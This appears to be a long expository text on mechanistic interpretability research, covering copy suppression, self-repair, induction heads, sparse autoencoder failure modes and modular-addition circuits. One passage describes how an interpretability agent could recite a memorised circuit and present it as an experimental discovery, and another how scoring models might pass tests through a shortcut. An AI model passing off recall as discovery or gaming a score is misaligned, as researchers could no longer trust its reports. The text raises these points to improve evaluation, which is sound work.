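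Even so, the researchers had learned much more about the head. "Negative name mover" described its behaviour on one kind of sentence, whereas "copy suppression" is a claim about its main role on any text, which the restricted ablation could have shown to be wrong. The claim is less secure for other models, because McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia family, but did not work out the mechanism.

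### Self-repair

Copy suppression also explains part of the backup behaviour. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation on IOI sentences to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. The researchers could not identify the signal that causes this shift. It does not seem to be the direction representing the predicted name, because removing that direction made little difference to most backup heads.

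Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether it also happens on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If no later component reacted to the loss of the head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. They therefore define

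self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in several families of models, especially in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model even did better without the head. Like redundant pathways, self-repair can make an ablated head look less important than it is.

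Some self-repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so *S* falls to *S′* and everything that remains grows by a factor of *S/S′*. If that factor is 1.02 and two tokens are 10 logits apart, the gap widens by 0.2, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get the figure and treat it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

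MLP units also contribute to the repair when they normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few units often account for much of the repair, but they differ from one text to another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the sampled tokens.

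Rushing and Nanda also report that, on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model, so they do more than fill in for ablated heads. One hypothesis, which they call speculative, is that several heads can do the same job, and the first to detect that the job is needed does it and signals that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, a later head receives no signal and does the job instead. Consistent with this, the backup heads began to move names when they received the input that normally goes to the name movers. However, induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes. Rushing and Nanda leave open why self-repair occurs. Some of it may be a side effect of ablation, which can put a model into states that no real text would produce.

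Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on IOI sentences increased self-repair for head 9.9, and again suggests dropout as part of the reason, while calling for more investigation.

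Researchers can now identify backup heads more easily. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find heads that become important only after other heads are removed. Head 10.6, one of the original eight backup heads, contributed 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed, while a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Backup heads also attend to the indirect object before any ablation. Ranking heads by this attention alone placed a backup head above a non-backup head in 96 per cent of pairs.

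Researchers do not yet know what prompts backup heads to act. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text. The backup response grew and copy suppression almost disappeared. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads still reacted, which is expected if they respond to what earlier heads have copied, but the backup heads did not compensate. In this model, losing that direct input does not seem to be enough to trigger the backup heads, and the signal may reach them through other components.

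### The circuit as a benchmark

Researchers now also use the IOI circuit as a tool for testing other methods, because they think they know how it works. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), for example, tests a new way of measuring components on the circuit and recovers both the backup response and the opposite sign of the negative heads. That test used 256 pairs of names but only one sentence template. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task to study failures, since GPT-2 small got about a fifth of the prompts wrong.

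A well-known result is a poor test of a system that was trained on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines AI agents meant to analyse models on their own. GPT-5 could recite the main parts of the IOI circuit, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An agent built on such a model could reproduce the circuit from memory and appear to have discovered it through experiments. The published circuit also failed the hardest completeness test in its original paper, so a method that finds different attention heads is not necessarily wrong.

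### Induction heads

Wang and colleagues recognised two heads in their circuit as induction heads, a type that researchers already knew how to test for. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had found them in tiny transformers without MLP blocks. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, and A now occurs again, an induction head raises the logit of B. On the sequence "A B … A", this works as follows:

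1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at B now also records that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query looks for keys that record a preceding A. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B into the residual stream at the second A, which makes B more likely as the next token.

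Induction heads follow a simple rule. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. To find B, it relies on an earlier head that adds information about A to the key at B. A model with one attention layer has no earlier head to do this, which explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works for pairs that never appeared in training.

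Researchers first used "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They wanted to study larger models, where they couldn't read the mechanism off the parameters, so they defined the heads by a test. The model receives a sequence of random tokens, followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language does not help the model predict them.

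Researchers could now test for induction heads in any transformer, but the definition no longer specified how the heads work. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2. There, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token that follows it.

### The abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads do much more than repeat text. Language models use context to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers tracked this ability through the training of 34 models by comparing each model's loss, or prediction error, on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th.

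In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of loss, and an improvement of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no abrupt improvement and did not form induction heads.

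After the change, the models also made the kind of mistake an induction head would make. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they became better at predicting names they had already seen, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Matching timing does not show that induction heads cause in-context learning. A model might, for example, first learn at that point to combine heads across layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

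new key at B = s × (key of B) + (1 − s) × (key of A)

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. A single layer can now do what previously took two. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

The strongest evidence came from ablation in small models without MLP blocks, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their full-scale models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as only correlational.

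Later researchers investigated when the change happens. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Formation also depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible parameter values, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to emerge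 grows with the square of the context length. Full-size models may be less simple, since Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and MLP blocks, although the core principle stays the same.

Olsson and colleagues also reported that they could not explain why a few heads in their larger models did well on prefix matching but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. McDougall and colleagues later compared this reversed induction with copy suppression in several models and found that heads that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked highest on both. Copy suppression thus offers a single explanation for two puzzles that different teams found on different tasks.

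### The induction score as a routine measurement

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token in the random-token test. Wang and colleagues used this test and a copying test to check the induction heads in the IOI circuit. The heads passed, but in that circuit their output mainly gives later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. The later heads use that position to avoid "John", not to predict a repeated token. The score therefore identified the type of head but not its function in the circuit.

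*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the prefix-matching score as a routine check. The paper mainly studies a group of heads, distinct from induction heads, that carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. To find out whether they had just rediscovered induction heads, the researchers calculated the score for every head in the model GPT-J. Several of their heads attended to the same places as induction heads on prompts with worked examples, but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens.

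*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) follows heads through training using "induction strength", which it describes as a common progress measure. The study calculates this as a head's attention to the correct label in the context minus its attention to the incorrect one. Olsson and colleagues used a different calculation, so readers cannot compare induction scores across papers without checking each paper's definition.

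Researchers have also begun to question the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry task information, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two kinds are distinct, but their scores are correlated. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some function-vector heads and make induction seem more important than it is. The importance of induction heads also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured falling loss over a long text, while work on function vectors usually tests whether a model can pick up a task from a few examples. Induction heads could be essential for one and much less important for the other.

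## What do researchers do with the parts their tools leave unexplained?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to read activations, but using them produced new things to explain. Some latents have no clear description, some are active on a large share of all text, and some fail to activate on inputs they should cover. Even very large autoencoders leave some reconstruction error. From 2024 onwards, researchers published papers specifically about these unexplained parts. In Rheinberger's terms, a technical object (a tool) had become an epistemic thing (an object of study), as the soluble liquid did when Zamecnik's group began to ask what was in it.

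### How a language model describes a latent

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that autoencoders for language models typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, far more than people can read through. Researchers therefore have one language model write a description of each latent and another test it. In an early version, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out, GPT-4 saw five of the twenty text fragments on which a latent was most active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a larger pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

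1. Run the model on ten million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another model, the scorer, which uses it to predict where the latent is active in other passages. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

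The scorer's task varies by method. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. A scorer that is right on 80 per cent of the active passages and 90 per cent of the inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

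Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million descriptions costs about $200, and that testing them by fuzzing costs over thirty times as much. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automatic scores are therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for human judgement.

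Scores also depend on how researchers choose the test passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which it describes as similar to earlier results. But in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, ten of the 14 test passages for each latent are random text. If none of those ten activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" is right 71 per cent of the time.

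A scorer may even do well without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents from GPT-2 small. The software had usually cut the activating passages so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, whatever the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. The records do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed randomly, the rule would still score 0.880.

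This does not prove that the scorers took the shortcut. They rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, although each scorer had only 16 such cases. Shuffling the descriptions among latents is a useful control. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

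### What a low score can mean

The explainer may have written a bad description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the most active examples tend to be too narrow, while those based on the full range of examples can be too vague. Their 32-token passages are also too short to show patterns that extend over longer text.

A latent may also be hard to explain because it mixes several properties. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when two properties often occur together, the sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to represent both with a single latent. A better explainer could list both properties without finding one concept that covers them.

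Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It had no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. Latents with lower fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) raises another possibility, that some latents depend heavily on context. In that study, latents that were active on a phrase but not once an adjective was added to it had slightly lower description scores on average, but the difference was too small to establish much.

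A latent might also score low because it tracks a concept people lack, but it could score just as low if the explainer missed an ordinary pattern. Kim and colleagues try to separate the causes of low scores by having three explainers describe each latent, applying three scoring methods, and having researchers check a sample by hand. They distinguish descriptions that miss a feature of spelling or grammar, descriptions that miss a topic or tone, and latents whose examples have no coherent pattern. Their scheme has no category for a latent whose examples belong together in a way nobody can name, so a researcher would probably file it under "no coherent pattern".

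One way to look for such latents is to test them without a description, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test of this sort on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge sees four examples that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. It did significantly better than chance on 61 of 141 latents, although the study itself uses a stricter standard. A latent that passes this test but has no accurate description would be a good candidate for an unfamiliar concept, but the test can only find patterns that the judge can recognise.

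### Dense latents

Usually fewer than 1 per cent of an autoencoder's latents are active on any one input. But some latents, which researchers call dense, are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Many researchers regarded them as defects, because training is supposed to make latents sparse and the texts that activate a dense latent often have nothing obvious in common. Some added a training penalty to get rid of them.

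In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If dense latents were only a product of training, they should have come back, but the new autoencoder had far fewer. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

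The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, but this test doesn't show whether the model uses it or whether each latent corresponds to one feature. Several sets of directions can cover the same part of the space, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may have found the wrong set.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity *s* that can be positive or negative:

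z₁ = max(s, 0) and z₂ = max(−s, 0)

For example, when *s* is −3, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is 3. The pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative values. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the pairs from the loss that the autoencoder minimises, and its result also fits the observation that dense latents are never active more than half the time. Two unexplained latents may therefore represent one unexplained quantity.

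Sun and colleagues also proposed functions for several groups of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. Others, including about a fifth of those at layer 25, raise or lower the logits of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Some in early layers imperfectly distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.

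One pair of latents seems to control how confident the model is. Some directions in the residual stream have little direct effect on the logits, but writing along them makes the stream longer, so the rescaling before the output shrinks all the logits. If two tokens are 2 logits apart, one is about 7.4 times as probable as the other, and shrinking the logits by a fifth reduces that ratio to about 5. When the researchers ablated this pair, the model became more confident, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. This evidence is stronger than a resemblance among examples because it comes from testing how the latents affect the output.

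Other pairs of latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished "casino facts" from "looking for a buyer" in one passage, and "healthcare" from "press conference" in another. The researchers turned up each latent and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. Its answer was uncertain in 4 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 71 per cent when they came from other passages. If these latents mark whatever topic is current, no fixed description of their subject matter will fit them.

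The paper's title is broader than its results, since Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they cannot yet tell which.

### Feature absorption

A latent with a convincing description can also fail to activate on some inputs that fit the description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. They chose this property because they could check the right answer for every token. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activations.

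In one autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe could detect the S there and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 was active on "short". The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

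Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation had almost no effect. They concluded that latent 1085 had absorbed the "starts with S" feature, and called this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder would combine two features into one latent. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength one. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, with a total activity of 2, or a single latent that points halfway between them, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single latent has a lower penalty. Because the word "short" always starts with S, combining them doesn't make the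 reconstruction worse.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so making the autoencoder larger doesn't solve the problem. Their measure probably misses many cases because it counts only those where a single latent takes over completely, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. It also needs a probe for a property that researchers already know. They could see that the latent failed to activate on "short" because they knew how to spell the word. If a latent represented something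 unfamiliar, they wouldn't know which inputs should activate it.

Later research has tried to predict absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) considers several related features that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, which share the general feature "fruit". If *k* of them are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount *α*, representing only the shared direction is cheaper when

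λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Using only the shared direction takes *k* − 1 fewer latents, each with a penalty of *λ*, but adds an error of *α*² for each of the *k* features. With three features and *α* = 0.5, the threshold for *λ* is 0.375. However, *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for a general direction that replaces specific ones, while in the "short" example a specific latent takes over from a general one. The formula therefore does not directly predict the failures that Chanin and colleagues measured.

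The problem also occurs with images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that absorption damages the concept hierarchies that autoencoders learn from them. They also report partial absorption, in which the general latent becomes weaker but doesn't switch off.

### Reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues found that as autoencoders grow, their error approaches a level above zero, which suggests that size alone will not eliminate it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked what this error consists of. They split it into two parts:

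e = Bh + n

Here *h* is the original activation, and *B* is the matrix that best predicts the error from *h*. The linear error is *Bh*, and the nonlinear error is *n*, the part that no matrix can predict from *h*.

Separating the linear part of an autoencoder's error from the rest can help identify missing latents. If the autoencoder has no latent for a feature with direction *w*, its error will contain roughly (*w·h*)*w*, which is a linear function of the activation *h*. A large linear error therefore suggests that the autoencoder could still learn more features.

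Across autoencoders for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear part accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, which the researchers summarise as about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in its squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

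In the middle layers, widening the autoencoder while keeping the number of active latents fixed reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. To test whether the two kinds of error differed, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic descriptions. These modest differences support the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but do not show what it contains instead.

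The nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise, since both it and the linear error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A better method for choosing the active latents cut the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Reconstructions from earlier components of the model predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so some of it may come from errors earlier in the network.

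*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to autoencoders trained only on clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, as one would expect if the clinical autoencoders had learned features that the general ones missed. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses the error as a signal. Inputs unlike the training data need more latents to describe them and often produce a larger error, which could help researchers detect such inputs.

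An autoencoder can have a small error and still miss features, as in the example of the three arrows in the plane. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, and one common design explained about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered only three of the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even for activations along a single direction, infinitely many autoencoders can achieve zero error, including some whose latents point in almost completely different directions.

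### Discard, label, group, redesign or investigate

Many studies set aside latents that are hard to interpret. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, calculates its interpretability score from 100 latents that passed filters for how they activate and in how many contexts, so the score does not cover the latents that failed. Filtering can also remove latents that look useless only on the chosen text. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the latents in one autoencoder were never active on their sample, but only 1 per cent were inactive on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Penalising dense latents is riskier still, because the signal they represent remains in the activations, and the autoencoder must either spread it over other latents or leave it in its reconstruction error.

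Provisional labels keep the latents available for later work. The prompt in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) lets the explainer classify a latent as "uninterpretable" instead of inventing a description. But other researchers may treat a provisional label as established. That study tests descriptions on five texts that activate the latent and five random ones. Random texts rarely include near misses, and five active texts can't reveal every exception. A description like "starts with S" could easily get a perfect score on this test even if the latent didn't activate on "short".

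Researchers can also study similar latents together. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for lowercase L and another for uppercase L, which together identified words beginning with that letter much better than either did alone. They add latents to a group while each addition clearly improves classification. This works when they know what the group should detect, but it can still miss an absorbing latent such as the one for "short", whose direction only slightly resembles the one for "starts with S". Similar latents may also represent different things, and Kim and colleagues have researchers compare pairs of them to see whether the boundary between them is meaningful or arbitrary.

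Other researchers redesign the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) is designed to learn a hierarchy of general and specific latents, and *Priors in Time* (2025) separates information that changes slowly over a text from information that is new at each token. Each design builds in an assumption about how the model represents information, and may hide whatever does not fit that assumption. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a hierarchical design recovered slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

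Investigating the unexplained parts directly is slow, and the results depend on what researchers think to look for. Sun and colleagues could identify latents for position, initial letters and parts of speech because they had ways to measure those properties. A dense latent that tracks something nobody has thought to measure would remain unexplained.

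## How do experimental systems produce questions nobody had planned to ask?

Interpretability researchers can easily vary an experimental system a little at a time, as Rheinberger describes. They can retrain a small network hundreds of times with one setting changed, or run the same analysis of a large model on one prompt after another. In the four systems below, these small variations led researchers to questions they had not set out to answer.

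### Geometric shapes in toy models

Elhage and colleagues built their toy models to learn why some neurons in large networks respond to one clear property when most do not. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they made up the data. Each input is a list of *n* numbers that stand for features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then recover it:

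h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by its assigned importance. The researchers kept this design fixed and varied the sparsity, importance and number of features.

With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

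A network can make fewer errors by storing two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other. A network that drops the second feature makes an error on 5 per cent of inputs, while one that stores the two in opposite directions makes an error only when both are present, on 0.25 per cent. As the features' sparsity or relative importance changes, the best arrangement switches abruptly, which the researchers compare to a phase change in physics.

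The shapes themselves were the surprise. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers raised the sparsity and tracked the average number of dimensions per stored feature. Instead of falling smoothly, it stayed close to 1 and then close to 1/2 for long stretches. To find out why, they calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

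Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including *i*. For two opposite directions, *D* is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions 120 degrees apart, it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at fractions that correspond to pairs (1/2), triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another would settle on a sphere.

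The researchers now had to ask whether such shapes still form when features differ. They made one of the five features in the pentagon rarer, and the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room for both. If there was room for only one, the network stored a single direction that mixed them. A researcher who found such a direction in a large model could not split it into its two properties, because the network would not have stored them separately.

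Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might well be peculiar to the toy model. Others have since used the same set-up to study different questions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a version with 1,000 features to study how performance depends on model size, and controls the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines when a network represents only some of its features and when it represents them all.

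### Modular addition, explained several times

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do it with 113 numbers instead of 12. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Their network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100 per cent on the others.

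By examining the trained parameters, they worked out how the network adds *a* and *b*:

1. It places each number on a circle, so that *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two points into the point for the sum, using cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching formula for the sine.
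3. For every possible answer *c*, the output layer calculates cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up these scores over several values of *k*.

The network needs several circles because a single one barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Different values of *k* put different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one circle usually scores much lower on another. This network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula with these five explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Deleting the five frequencies made the network no better than chance, and deleting all the others slightly improved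 its performance.

Nanda and colleagues could then measure the circle mechanism throughout training. It had grown gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly jumped. The jump came while weight decay was removing the memorised answers, not when the network acquired its method.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) re-examined how networks do modular addition by varying their attention. Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda's team found the Clock. It relies on attention to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. They added a setting that runs from ordinary attention to constant attention, which weights every position equally whatever the input. Networks with constant attention still learned to add perfectly, this time modulo 59.

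They did so by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of slices in the "Pizza", a midpoint belongs to. ReLUs can do this without multiplying. The method fails when *a* and *b* lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer *c* therefore contains an extra factor:

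Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

When the researchers cut the constant-attention network down to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. One circle gave the right answer on 32.8 per cent of pairs, but three together were right on 91.4 per cent.

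Strong attention led to the Clock algorithm and weak attention to the Pizza, with a sharp transition between them. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. They now asked how to find and classify unfamiliar algorithms systematically.

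If small changes in design produce different algorithms, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the algorithms really differ. They compare both algorithms to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In their account, the neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to every group.

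In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the networks that Zhong's team had published. At that point a Clock should show a circle and a Pizza a filled disc, but both networks showed a disc. They also proved that the Clock's circle cannot arise if each neuron's input is one cosine in *a* plus one in *b* and the two cosines have matching distributions of phases. Hundreds of trained networks fitted these assumptions well.

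The two papers have the same lead authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail a description should include. Zhong's two networks differed in how strongly the logit of the right answer depended on the gap between *a* and *b*. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know about that difference, even if both networks belong to one family.

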